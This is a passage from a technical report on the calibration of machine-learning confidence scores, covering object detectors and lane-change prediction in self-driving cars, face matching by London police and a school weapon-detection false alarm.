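| FixMatch, 10,000 | 78.1% | 78.1% | 14.7% | 13.9% |

The gain for UDA is large, but Loh and colleagues also made its pseudo-labels less extreme and changed how it selected them, so better calibration may not be the cause. If every bin was overconfident, higher accuracy accounts for 15.7 points of the 18.1-point reduction in ECE. With 10,000 labels, FixMatch became slightly better calibrated but no more accurate. Similarly, CalibrateMix reduced FixMatch's ECE on ImageNet from 9.44% to 8.45%, while the error rate stayed at about 43.6%.

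The changes during training are better evidence. With 400 labels, the accuracy of ordinary UDA and FixMatch rose at first and then fell, while their confidence kept rising and more of the pseudo-labels they accepted were wrong. In the modified version of UDA, accuracy and the quality of the accepted labels kept improving. This is what one would expect if overconfidence caused the networks to accept wrong labels and training on those labels made them more overconfident. That explanation also fits the larger gains when labels were scarce, since a network with few correct labels has less to counteract its mistakes.

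## Perception systems in self-driving cars

FixMatch and the methods that followed it give one label to a whole image. A self-driving car must also locate objects, so its perception system usually includes an object detector. For each camera image, the detector produces a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence, such as "pedestrian, 0.8" for a box around someone at the kerb. The list can have any length and can leave objects out, which makes calibration harder to measure.

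### When a box counts as correct

A predicted box almost never exactly matches the one an annotator drew. Researchers compare the two by their intersection over union, the area they share divided by the total area they cover. A detection counts as correct if its class is right and its intersection over union exceeds a threshold, often 0.5 according to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025).

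Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*, adapted ECE to detectors by replacing accuracy with precision, the fraction of detections that are correct. If a detector gives 100 boxes a confidence of 0.9, 90 of them should be correct. In its simplest form, their detection ECE (D-ECE) is

$$\text{D-ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{prec}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|,$$

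where N is the number of detections.

The required overlap has a large effect on D-ECE. Küppers and colleagues tested the Faster R-CNN detector on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Its D-ECE was 19.2% with a required overlap of 0.6 and 32.5% with 0.75, although its boxes and confidences were the same. If the detector was overconfident in every bin, about 13% of its boxes had an overlap between the two thresholds.

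A fixed threshold is also stricter for small objects. A predicted box that is 3 pixels too far to the left still has an overlap of 0.93 with a nearby pedestrian 80 pixels wide, but only 0.45 with a distant one 8 pixels wide, which counts as a mistake. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) describes this problem for people filmed from drones but treats overlap as stable for cameras on vehicles, which seems too optimistic for distant pedestrians.

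The full version of D-ECE also groups detections by the position and size of their boxes. For one detector, the error grew towards the edges of the image, where a pedestrian stepping into the road often first appears. But correcting for position helped little. Faster R-CNN's D-ECE, measured with position included, was 5.1% after Küppers and colleagues recalibrated it by confidence alone, and 4.6% when they also used position. Box size mattered much more for another detector, SSD, where including it in the correction reduced the error from 10.7% to 4.7%. These versions of D-ECE used 512 bins, so noise probably accounts for part of the remaining error. The calculation also left out bins with fewer than eight detections, which could include rare but important cases.

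### Confidence that includes the quality of the box

D-ECE treats a box that barely passes the threshold the same as a perfect one. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023), in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, therefore introduced localisation-aware ECE (LaECE). It compares confidence with precision multiplied by the mean overlap of the correct boxes, and averages the result over the K classes:

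$$\text{LaECE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m^c|}{N^c}\,\big|\mathrm{conf}(B_m^c) - \mathrm{prec}(B_m^c)\times \overline{\mathrm{IoU}}(B_m^c)\big|.$$

Suppose a detector gives 100 boxes a confidence of 0.9, and 90 are correct, with a mean overlap of 0.8. Its D-ECE is zero, but its LaECE is 0.9 − (0.9 × 0.8) = 0.18.

Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, remove the overlap threshold from D-ECE, so that a detector's confidence in each predicted box should equal that box's overlap with the ground truth. In one of their examples, the boxes around two cars have overlaps of 0.74 and 0.48. D-ECE with a threshold of 0.5 counts the first box as correct and the second as wrong, whereas under their measure the confidences should be 0.74 and 0.48.

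This gives more information about the boxes but makes the confidence less useful for braking. A value of 0.5 could mean that a pedestrian is certainly there but the box is loose, or that the box would fit perfectly but there is only an even chance of a pedestrian. Braking should depend on the probability that someone is in the way, so D-ECE with a low overlap threshold seems the better choice, with box accuracy reported separately.

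### Results on road images

Researchers have found miscalibration in many kinds of detector. In *Can We Trust You?* (2019), Feng, Rosenbaum and colleagues found it in a network that locates objects with lidar, which measures distance with laser light. They greatly reduced it by recalibration. *Beyond Classification* (2023) tested common detectors on three datasets, including the German street scenes of Cityscapes, and describes the detectors as "intrinsically miscalibrated".

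Training settings can matter more than a special calibration method. Kuzucu and colleagues compared D-DETR, a transformer-based detector, with Cal-DETR, a version trained to be better calibrated. Earlier papers had trained both on Cityscapes with settings meant for COCO, which has about 40 times as many training images. Kuzucu and colleagues trained them four times longer and on larger images. Average precision, in the last column, is a common measure of detection accuracy, and higher is better.

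| Detector | Training settings | D-ECE on Cityscapes | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-DETR | COCO | 13.8% | 26.8% |
| Cal-DETR | COCO | 8.4% | 28.4% |
| D-DETR | Cityscapes | 2.9% | 36.1% |
| Cal-DETR | Cityscapes | 4.0% | 34.9% |

With suitable training, the ordinary detector was slightly better than Cal-DETR on both measures. Cal-DETR's apparent advantage seems to have come largely from comparing it with a poorly trained detector.

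Kuzucu and colleagues also criticise the usual practice of computing D-ECE only from boxes with confidence above 0.30. In their tests on COCO, Cal-DETR performed better than temperature scaling at that cutoff but worse at every other one. Including low-confidence boxes causes a different problem, because their confidences cluster near zero and they can dominate the average. If 100 boxes have a confidence of 0.9 and a precision of 0.7, D-ECE is 0.2. Adding 900 calibrated boxes with confidences near zero reduces it to 0.02, although the original 100 are still just as overconfident.

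Recalibration can make calibration worse when the images used for fitting differ from those in use. The object detector D-DETR had a detection expected calibration error (D-ECE) of 12.8% on COCO. Kuzucu and colleagues recalibrated it with isotonic regression, which replaces each confidence with a fitted frequency. Fitting on other COCO images reduced the error to 1.3%, but fitting on a different collection of everyday photographs raised it to 14.2%. Earlier comparisons on Cityscapes had made the same mistake by fitting the correction on BDD100K, a set of driving images that includes night, rain and snow.

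Oksuz and colleagues tested driving detectors under distribution shift. They trained the detectors on nuImages, a collection of road images, and tested them on 45,000 images from BDD100K and on copies with fog, blur, noise and other corruptions. In slides on the same work, Dokania, Oksuz and Joy report LaECE of about 10% to 20% on the test data and significantly better performance on the validation images, which came from nuImages. Low error on the validation images was therefore a poor predictor of error on other roads. These figures aren't comparable with D-ECE, because part of any LaECE may come from loose bounding boxes.

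### Pedestrians who never get a box

Calibration measures for detectors leave out the objects a detector misses, which is a serious limitation. Küppers and colleagues note that a missed object has no confidence score, so it can't be included in D-ECE. The same is true of LaECE.

A detector with a lower D-ECE can miss more pedestrians. Suppose a set of test images contains 100 pedestrians. Detector A produces 60 boxes with confidence 0.9, of which 54 are correct, so its D-ECE is zero even though it misses 46 pedestrians. Detector B produces the same boxes and 30 more with confidence 0.4, of which 18 are correct. B misses only 28 pedestrians, but its D-ECE is 0.067 because its confidence in the additional boxes is too low.

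Kuzucu and colleagues recommend pairing calibration error with a measure that counts missed objects. Their choice, the localisation-recall-precision error (LRP), is

$$\text{LRP} = \frac{\text{false boxes} + \text{missed objects} + \text{sum of } (1 - \text{overlap}) \text{ over correct boxes}}{\text{false boxes} + \text{missed objects} + \text{correct boxes}}.$$

If the correct boxes have a mean overlap of 0.8, LRP is 0.59 for detector A and 0.51 for detector B, so B ranks higher. LRP counts a false box and a missed pedestrian equally, whereas the braking example treated a miss as 1,000 times worse.

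Detectors typically generate many candidate boxes and then discard those that look like background, duplicate others or have low confidence, so a missed pedestrian may have been covered by a discarded box. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) finds that this filtering strongly affects calibration, and recommends measures that also cover the background predictions. If a car should brake at a pedestrian probability of 0.001, a confidence cutoff of 0.30 removes many of the candidates relevant to braking. Keeping all the candidates doesn't help, however, if none of them covers the pedestrian.

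Oksuz and colleagues offer another safeguard, in which the system rejects a whole image if even its three most confident detections are uncertain. Given one driving image and one image containing none of the objects the detector had learned, the method assigned higher uncertainty to the unfamiliar image about 97% of the time. But a street scene with three clearly visible cars and one missed pedestrian would pass, because the confident car detections would keep the image's uncertainty low.

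### Two minutes of video

Test images taken from video also contain much less information than the same number of independent images. A camera that records 25 frames per second takes 3,000 frames in two minutes. In the braking example, 3,000 independent images without a pedestrian were enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the pedestrian frequency was below the car's threshold, but 3,000 frames from two minutes on an empty road don't justify that conclusion.

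If a test set has n frames, with m frames of each pedestrian, and ρ is the correlation between the results on two frames of the same pedestrian, the effective number of independent frames is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

For 100 pedestrians filmed for four seconds each, n is 10,000 and m is 100. With a correlation of 0.5, the 10,000 frames provide about as much information as 200 independent frames. If the detector is either right on every frame of a pedestrian or wrong on every frame, they provide only as much as 100.

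Detections of the same pedestrian in successive frames are correlated, which greatly raises the calibration error that chance alone produces. With ten equally full bins and a precision of 90%, a perfectly calibrated detector would have a detection expected calibration error (D-ECE) of about 0.8% on 10,000 independent detections. If the detections instead came from 100 pedestrians seen in 100 frames each, and each pedestrian's detections all fell into one bin and were all right or all wrong, the D-ECE would be about 7%. A confidence interval that treats the frames as independent would be far too narrow.

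Engineers can avoid this by resampling whole tracks, where a track is the sequence of frames showing one object. They should also keep each track entirely within the training, calibration or test set. Otherwise, the test set will contain near-copies of images used to fit the correction.

### One ensemble member per frame

The similarity of neighbouring frames can also be useful, because it lets an ensemble run with less computation. In *Predictive Performance and Calibration of Deep Ensembles Spread Over Time*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, Bodin and Meding (2023) ran only one network on each frame and averaged its prediction with those that the other networks had made on earlier frames. The frames show slightly different views of the same object, so the average resembles that of an ordinary ensemble.

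In one study, 18-layer ResNets were trained to recognise traffic signs in single images and tested on sequences of 11 frames. An ensemble of five networks spread over the frames was about as accurate as an ordinary ensemble of five, with 20% of the computation, and more accurate than a single network. On familiar kinds of sign, its calibration was also similar to the ordinary ensemble's.

The evidence on calibration is less clear when conditions change. The thesis concludes that the calibration of an ensemble spread over time is more robust to altered images than that of a single network. However, it also reports that no model was clearly better or worse in the detailed results for darker, greyer and lower-contrast images. On the sequences, temperature scaling raised the ensembles' ECE but improved the calibration part of their Brier score. This could happen if temperature scaling reduced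 a few large gaps between confidence and accuracy, which count more in the Brier score than in ECE, while adding many small ones.

Traffic signs are an easy case for this method because they don't suddenly enter the car's path. A pedestrian might appear from behind a van, and each of five networks might output a pedestrian probability of 0.9 once it processes an image of them. In the first frame, only one network has processed such an image, so the average is about 0.18. A car that brakes when the average exceeds 0.001 would react in that frame, but one with a threshold of 0.5 would not react until the third.

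### Predicting lane changes

Calibration also matters for predictions about what other drivers will do. In *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty*, Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti (2026) predict whether a vehicle will stay in its lane or move left or right within the next four seconds. Their data come from drone recordings of German motorways on sunny days. The inputs are the vehicle's speed and acceleration, and the distances and relative speeds of up to six neighbouring vehicles.

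Kılınç and colleagues tested two models, one built from bell curves (a Gaussian mixture) and one from decision trees (gradient boosting). A filter combines the model's output for each frame with the probabilities from the previous frames. It assumes that each frame provides independent evidence once the driver's intention is known, which they acknowledge is only approximately true. If each frame doubles the odds of a lane change, ten independent frames would multiply them by about 1,000, but ten copies of the same frame should only double them. Dependent frames can therefore make the predictions too extreme, as well as making the test set look larger than it is.

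The study compared three ways of recalibrating the filtered probabilities:

- Isotonic regression sorts the cases by predicted probability and fits a staircase that never goes down. If the observed frequency falls from one group to the next, it merges them. Equal groups with frequencies of 0.30 and 0.25 would both get 0.275.
- Beta calibration fits three numbers a, b and c, and replaces the log-odds of p with a log p + b log(1 − p) + c. With a = 1/T, b = −1/T and c = 0, it is the same as temperature scaling for two classes.
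- Venn-ABERS fits isotonic regression twice for each new case, once as if the vehicle changes lane and once as if it doesn't. This gives two probabilities, say 0.80 and 0.84, which the method combines into a single value of 0.81. A wide interval warns that the calibration data say little about such cases.

Venn-ABERS is mathematically guaranteed to be calibrated only for independent cases. Kılınç and colleagues point out that this guarantee therefore doesn't strictly apply to their frames.

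The ECE below is for the probability of a lane change in either direction. It uses ten bins and is averaged over three samples of the test data.

| Model | Correction | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | none | 89.8% | 9.3% |
| Gaussian mixture | isotonic regression | 89.4% | 3.6% |
| Gaussian mixture | beta calibration | 89.2% | 5.4% |
| Gaussian mixture | Venn-ABERS | 89.4% | 4.1% |
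| Gradient boosting | none | 94.4% | 5.6% |
| Gradient boosting | isotonic regression | 95.0% | 2.2% |
| Gradient boosting | beta calibration | 94.9% | 3.1% |
| Gradient boosting | Venn-ABERS | 95.2% | 3.4% |

Recalibration clearly helped, but the evidence that isotonic regression is the best method is weak. Each sample contained only about 480 moments, one per vehicle to avoid dependent frames. In a sample this small, a perfectly calibrated model could have an ECE of up to about 2.5% by chance if it were as accurate as gradient boosting, and up to 3.6% if it were as accurate as the Gaussian mixture. The best figures in the table are no higher than these.

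Uncorrected gradient boosting had a low average calibration error, but when it gave a lane change a probability between 0.2 and 0.4, lane changes were much more common than predicted. This error is dangerous because a car relying on these probabilities would leave too little room for vehicles about to cut in.

A more serious limitation is that the test set contained equal numbers of left changes, right changes and vehicles staying in their lane, whereas lane changes are much rarer in real traffic. Suppose a lane change follows only 2% of moments on the road. By Bayes' theorem, an observation for which 90% is the correct probability of a change in the balanced set would then have a probability of about 8% in traffic. An ECE of 2.2% on the balanced set therefore doesn't show that the probabilities would be right in traffic. They would first need adjusting for the true frequency of lane changes.

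Kılınç and colleagues also tested accuracy with up to 80% of the data on neighbouring vehicles missing. Gradient boosting lost less than half a point of accuracy when missing values were replaced with the last known ones. The calibration results appear to cover only complete data, so it is unknown whether the probabilities also remain reliable when sensors fail.

### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and with each change it stopped using her earlier movements to predict where she would go. It therefore failed to predict that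 she would cross the car's path.

The system recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response to avoid reacting to false alarms, so the car began to slow down only 0.2 seconds before impact. The board concluded that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone, and it also criticised Uber's safety procedures.

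The report's timeline lists the system's classifications and predicted paths but no confidences or calibration errors, so it can't show whether the classifier was overconfident or whether recalibration would have prevented the crash. Better probabilities might have made the one-second delay unnecessary, but they wouldn't have restored the discarded record of Herzberg's movements.

The equipment in the crash worked as its designers intended, and ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in vehicle electronics, doesn't address this kind of failure. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards caused by a system's inadequate design or perception when nothing has broken.

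ECE isn't designed to detect whether a classifier's label for the same object changes from frame to frame. If a classifier gives each of its labels a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time, its ECE is zero, even if it keeps changing its label for the same person. Kılınç and colleagues measure these changes with the flip rate, the share of consecutive frame pairs in which the predicted class changes. Their filter reduced the flip rate by about a third compared with a model that received several frames at once, with similar accuracy.

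## Face matching and weapon detection on surveillance video

Lane changes are rarer in traffic than in a balanced test set, so probabilities fitted on such a set are too high on the road. The problem is worse in video surveillance because the targets are even rarer. Perhaps one passer-by in 10,000 is on a police watchlist, and almost no frame from a school camera shows a gun.

### Similarity scores and probabilities

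A face-matching network turns each photograph of a face into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Its developers train it to give photographs of the same person similar embeddings. The usual way to compare two embeddings $z_1$ and $z_2$ is their cosine similarity,

$$s = \frac{z_1 \cdot z_2}{\|z_1\|\,\|z_2\|},$$

which runs from −1 to 1. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the system reports a match.

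A face matcher's similarity score is different from the probability that two photographs show the same person. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023), a study for the UK's National Physical Laboratory, tested NEC's NeoFace, which two British police forces use. In about 4,000 searches of a database of some 178,000 photographs, the highest score between two different people, apart from a pair of identical twins, was 0.653. The right person scored below 0.653 in only 13 searches. Nearly every comparison that scored above 0.6 in this test was therefore a true match. The twins scored between 0.7 and 0.8 against each other, which is typical of two photographs of one person.

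ECE applies only after someone has converted the scores into probabilities, for example by fitting isotonic regression or beta calibration to pairs with known answers. The conversion depends on how common true matches are among those pairs. Let π be their share, and let $f_1(s)$ and $f_0(s)$ be the relative frequencies of the score s among true matches and among pairs of different people. By Bayes' theorem,

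$$\frac{P(\text{match} \mid s)}{P(\text{no match} \mid s)} = \frac{f_1(s)}{f_0(s)} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

The first factor depends on the network and the quality of the images. The second depends only on how many true matches there are to find. If their share changes from π to π′, one can correct a calibrated probability by multiplying its odds by

$$\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

This works only if the first factor stays the same, which is doubtful when the test used sharp photographs and the camera films a crowd.

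### Nine true alerts and twenty false ones

Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera and 10 of them are on the watchlist. The system flags 90% of the people on the list and 0.02% of everyone else, so it raises 9 true alerts and about 20 false ones. About 31% of its alerts are correct. The table shows how this share changes with the number of people on the watchlist in the crowd.

| Listed people per 100,000 | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
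|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 20 | 4% |
| 10 | 9 | 20 | 31% |
| 100 | 90 | 20 | 82% |
| 50,000 | 45,000 | 10 | 99.98% |

The last row is a test set of half listed people and half unlisted people. A system calibrated on that set would give every alert a confidence of 99.98%, and its ECE on the set would be zero. On the street in the second row, fewer than a third of those alerts would be right. Correcting the odds for the number of listed people in the crowd would fix this, but nobody knows that number in advance. Confirmed alerts from earlier days give an estimate, though it may not hold for another street or another watchlist.

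### Rare alerts in a large average

Badly miscalibrated alerts can have almost no effect on ECE. Suppose a weapon detector processes a million frames and raises 200 alerts with confidence 0.95, of which only 50 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70. If the alerts have their own bin, they add only

$$\frac{200}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 0.70 = 0.00014$$

to ECE. That is about a ninetieth of the 1.26% that the 110-layer ResNet had after temperature scaling. A detector that never raised an alert could also have an ECE near zero, much like the forecaster who always announces the base rate.

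The obvious remedy is to compute the error on the alerts alone, dividing by the number of alerts instead of the number of frames, which gives 0.70 here. This selects cases by the classifier's output, an approach that also suited the braking decision. It requires little extra labeling because staff usually check every alert, and their verdicts can serve as labels.

Like D-ECE for object detectors, this number excludes targets the detector missed, so an engineer also needs a detection rate. Nobody checks the frames without an alert, so measuring that rate usually requires a staged test with known targets.

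### Calibration for each group of people

A conversion can be accurate overall and wrong for every group. Salvador, Cairns and colleagues (2021), in *FairCal*, examined this for face verification, the task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person. They measured calibration with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) error instead of ECE. It sorts the N pairs by their match probability c, adds up the differences between outcome y (1 for a match, 0 otherwise) and probability, and takes the largest running total:

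$$\mathrm{KS} = \max_i \frac{1}{N}\Big|\sum_{j \le i}(y_j - c_j)\Big|.$$

The KS error needs no bins, and with unlimited data it can't exceed the calibration error of the match probability. For a FaceNet network, tested on pairs of photographs from four ethnic groups, the results were:

| Pairs | One conversion for everyone | FairCal |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.78% | 0.81% |
| African | 6.16% | 1.11% |
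| Asian | 5.74% | 1.41% |
| Caucasian | 12.06% | 1.29% |
| Indian | 1.53% | 1.70% |

The overall error could be as low as 0.78% only because the groups' errors largely cancelled out. The paper attributes the high figure for Caucasian faces to the network's above-average accuracy on them, which the shared conversion underestimated.

KS measures the size of the calibration error but not its direction, so the table doesn't show whose match probabilities were too high, but false matches give a better idea. In one test, a single threshold was set so that 5% of all pairs of different people matched. False matches were then 15 times as common for Black people as for white people. FairCal reduced this ratio to 1.2.

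FairCal sorts the embeddings into 100 clusters of similar faces, such as Indian men with moustaches, and fits a separate beta calibration for each, so it doesn't need ethnicity labels. If the two photographs fall into different clusters, it averages the probabilities from the two clusters' calibrations, giving the larger cluster more weight.

The benefit was much smaller for ArcFace, a more accurate network. Its mean KS error over eight groups in a second collection fell only from 2.57% to 2.49%. True matches made up half of the pairs in the first collection and a quarter in the second, so neither conversion would be right for a crowd, where true matches are much rarer. Salvador and colleagues expect a substantially different dataset to need a new calibration.

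Calibration within groups can also conflict with equal error rates. Suppose the system flags 90% of listed people and 0.02% of others in each of two groups, but 10 per 100,000 people are listed in the first group and 20 in the second. An alert is right 31% of the time in the first group and 47% in the second, so no single confidence value is calibrated for both. Salvador and colleagues cite proofs that calibration within groups, equal false-match rates and equal missed-match rates can't all hold in practice. They give up equal missed-match rates, because in policing a false match can lead to a false arrest.

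### The National Physical Laboratory's test

Mansfield's study also tested live recognition. In July and August 2022, 405 volunteers, mostly acting extras, walked among ordinary crowds past police cameras in London and Cardiff. NeoFace later processed the recordings. At the default threshold of 0.60, it recognised 89% of the volunteers when they were on the watchlist. For people not on a watchlist of 10,000 photographs, the estimated false-alert rate was 0.017%, or 1 in 6,000.

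Mansfield extrapolated this second figure from a test against 178,000 photographs, in which 12 of about 4,000 passes produced a false match. Mansfield divided that rate by 17.8 because a shorter list offers fewer chances of a false match.

The table gives the results with somewhat stricter face-detection settings. Its last column applies these results to a crowd with 10 listed people per 100,000.

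| Threshold | Listed people recognised | False-alert rate | Alerts that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 82% | below 0.004% | at least 67% |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.014% | 38% |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.027% | 25% |
| 0.56 | 94% | 0.065% | 13% |

The two measured rates don't depend on how many listed people walk past, so they can be applied to other places more easily than the figures in the last column. They still vary with conditions. The recognition rate was 83% on the most crowded day in Oxford Street and 94% in Cardiff. The study doesn't report match probabilities or calibration error.

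At a threshold of 0.56, 22 of the 33 people with false matches were Black, although Black volunteers made 29% of the passes. At 0.60, seven people had false matches, and the study reports that the differences between groups were not statistically significant. This is hard to accept for age, because all seven were between 21 and 30, an age group that made about a quarter of the passes. If age made no difference, the chance of all seven being in the same age group, out of the study's four, would be well below 1 in 1,000.

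When NeoFace searched a database for the person in a still photograph, it ranked the right person first every time. But every volunteer was in the database. If only half the people police search for are in theirs, the top candidate will be wrong at least half the time, because a search without a threshold returns a candidate even when the person is absent.

### Newer figures from London

False alerts have been much rarer in use than the test suggested. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 10 false alerts from more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, a rate of 0.0003%. The laboratory's rate of 0.017% would have produced about 500. A higher threshold could explain the difference, since the laboratory found no false matches at 0.64. Watchlist size can't explain it, because Reuters' *On London's streets, facial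 recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) puts the list at about 17,000 people, and a longer list should produce more false alerts.

The London newspaper South West Londoner gives a different rate from the deployment records, 87.5% in 2020 and 0.56% in 2025. This is apparently the share of alerts that were false, while the police figure is a share of all faces. An officer who has just received an alert needs the share of alerts. If both figures cover roughly the same period, the cameras raised about 1,800 alerts and more than 99% were right, far better than the 31% in the example, so high confidence in those alerts would have been justified. However, officers themselves judged which alerts were false, and the figures don't include listed people whom the cameras missed.

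Two later trials had nearly the same false-alert rate but very different numbers of arrests. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports one false alert and 173 arrests from 470,000 faces in Croydon, which police chose for its high crime rate. Liang's (2026) *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* reports one false match from more than 500,000 faces on the railways, and no arrests directly from face recognition. If the number of arrests roughly reflects the number of true alerts, an alert in Croydon was much more likely to be correct.

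According to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, eight of the ten false alerts in the police's annual report involved Black people. The police called the sample very small and the imbalance statistically insignificant. By an ordinary two-sided test, the imbalance is insignificant only if Black people made up at least 44% of the faces scanned.

A correct match doesn't necessarily justify a stop either. Big Brother Watch (2025), a civil liberties group, objects that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. Some were on the list because of court-imposed restrictions. Officers can't use a calibrated match probability alone to decide whether they should question these people.

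### What officers do with a match

The laboratory's test left out human review, which can correct a false match or make its consequences worse. The Metropolitan Police report that officers didn't stop four of the ten people with false alerts and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes. But South West Londoner reports that in 2024 officers held Shaun Thompson, a community worker, for 30 minutes after a false match, even though he showed them several identity documents.

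Police also rely on human review for searches of stored photographs. The Home Office's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* acknowledges bias in the algorithm behind the Police National Database, but expresses confidence that training and working practices protect the public. However, Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that a later inspection found investigators did not always corroborate a match before acting on it. A match does not meet the legal requirement for identification evidence, but about a third of officers surveyed were wrong or unsure about this.

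### A bag of crisps at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, a weapon-detection system mistook a student's snack bag for a gun at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The system, Omnilert, processes video from more than 7,000 school cameras in the county. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline:

- 7:04 p.m.: Omnilert issued an alert.
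- 7:05 to 7:06: Two school safety officials and a police representative reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
- 7:17: The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct.
- 7:23: The first officer arrived.

The student, Taki Allen, told The Baltimore Banner that police pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. They found only a Doritos bag.

The classifier's error was the false alert at 7:04. In Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School*, an Omnilert spokesman attributes it to the lighting, the bag's colouring and the way Allen held it. This error doesn't show that the system was miscalibrated, because even a perfectly calibrated detector raises many false alerts when its threshold is set low, as the danger of missing a gun justifies. If each of the 7,000 cameras supplied one frame per second, a false-alert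 rate of one in 10 million frames would mean about 60 false alerts a day.

The public accounts are not enough to judge whether Omnilert's confidence was reasonable. Neither the school district's statement nor Omnilert's reported explanation gives the alert's confidence, the threshold, the calibration error or the number of earlier false alerts.

Recalibrating the detector wouldn't have fixed this failure, because the human response failed after reviewers had already corrected the classifier. Seventeen minutes after the reviewers cancelled the alert, officers at the school were responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". A district spokesperson said the principal had not known about the cancellation. The district promised annual training on its alert procedures, and the police said they would remind school officers what to do after hours.
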